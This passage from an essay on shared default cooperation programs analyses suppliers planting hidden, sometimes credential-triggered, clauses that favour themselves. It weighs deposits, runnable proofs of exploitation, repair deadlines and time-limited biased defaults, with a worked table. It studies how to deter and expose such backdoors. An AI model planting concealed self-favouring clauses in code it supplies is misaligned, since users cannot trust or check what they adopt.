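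Users could demand a deposit that the promoter forfeits if somebody exposes a planted clause. This makes L larger and removes the delay, and it works even if the managers who planted the clause have left. But it gives rivals a reason to make false accusations. If an honest promoter has a 1 per cent chance per period of losing a deposit of 30 to a false accusation, supplying the default costs it 0.3 per period on average. A promoter that earned only 0.2 would stop, and users might be left with suppliers who earn more by cheating.

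The rules should therefore require an accuser to produce something others can run, such as a program that earns more than 3 on average against two separate copies of the published default. If a clause depends on a credential, the accuser could substitute a test key. A suspicious record of moves should lead to an investigation, not a penalty, since APavlov's opponents produced such a record without any known arrangement. Accusers could also post a small deposit of their own, which they would lose if their program didn't work.

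This standard would miss some biases, including a prover that fails more often on outsiders' code. In such cases, a deadline for repairs seems fairer than a fine, because an honest supplier could easily make the same mistake. But a repair order would deter less than a fine, because the supplier would keep what it had already gained.

### The cost of waiting for something better

Competitions and committees take time. AES took almost five years from NIST's first announcement to the published standard, and SHA-3 took almost eight. MCP went from release to a shared foundation in about thirteen months, so a competition as slow as these might produce a cooperation program after developers had already settled on another.

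Outsiders can reduce this cost by accepting a biased default for a limited time. The two buyers from the earlier example, with orders of 80 and 20, save 100 a month by ordering together. The table gives their totals over five years if agreeing on an equal split would take two years.

| Plan | Smaller buyer | Larger buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the proportional split | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| Make no deal for two years, then split equally | 1,800 | 1,800 |
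| Split proportionally for two years, then equally | 2,280 | 3,720 |

The smaller buyer does best under the temporary arrangement. The larger buyer would rather keep the proportional split permanently, but it prefers the temporary arrangement to two years without a deal. So it should agree to an end date if the smaller buyer can convince it that the smaller buyer would otherwise wait.

The end date should be in the program before anyone adopts it, because a promise to reconsider the terms later is worth little once leaving is expensive. All copies would then drop the old rule on the same day, so no user would have to switch alone. If the new rule isn't ready by then, the buyers could lose 100 a month while they argue. To avoid this, the program could toss a coin between the two rules from that day on, which would give the smaller buyer 35 a month on average until they agreed on something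 else.
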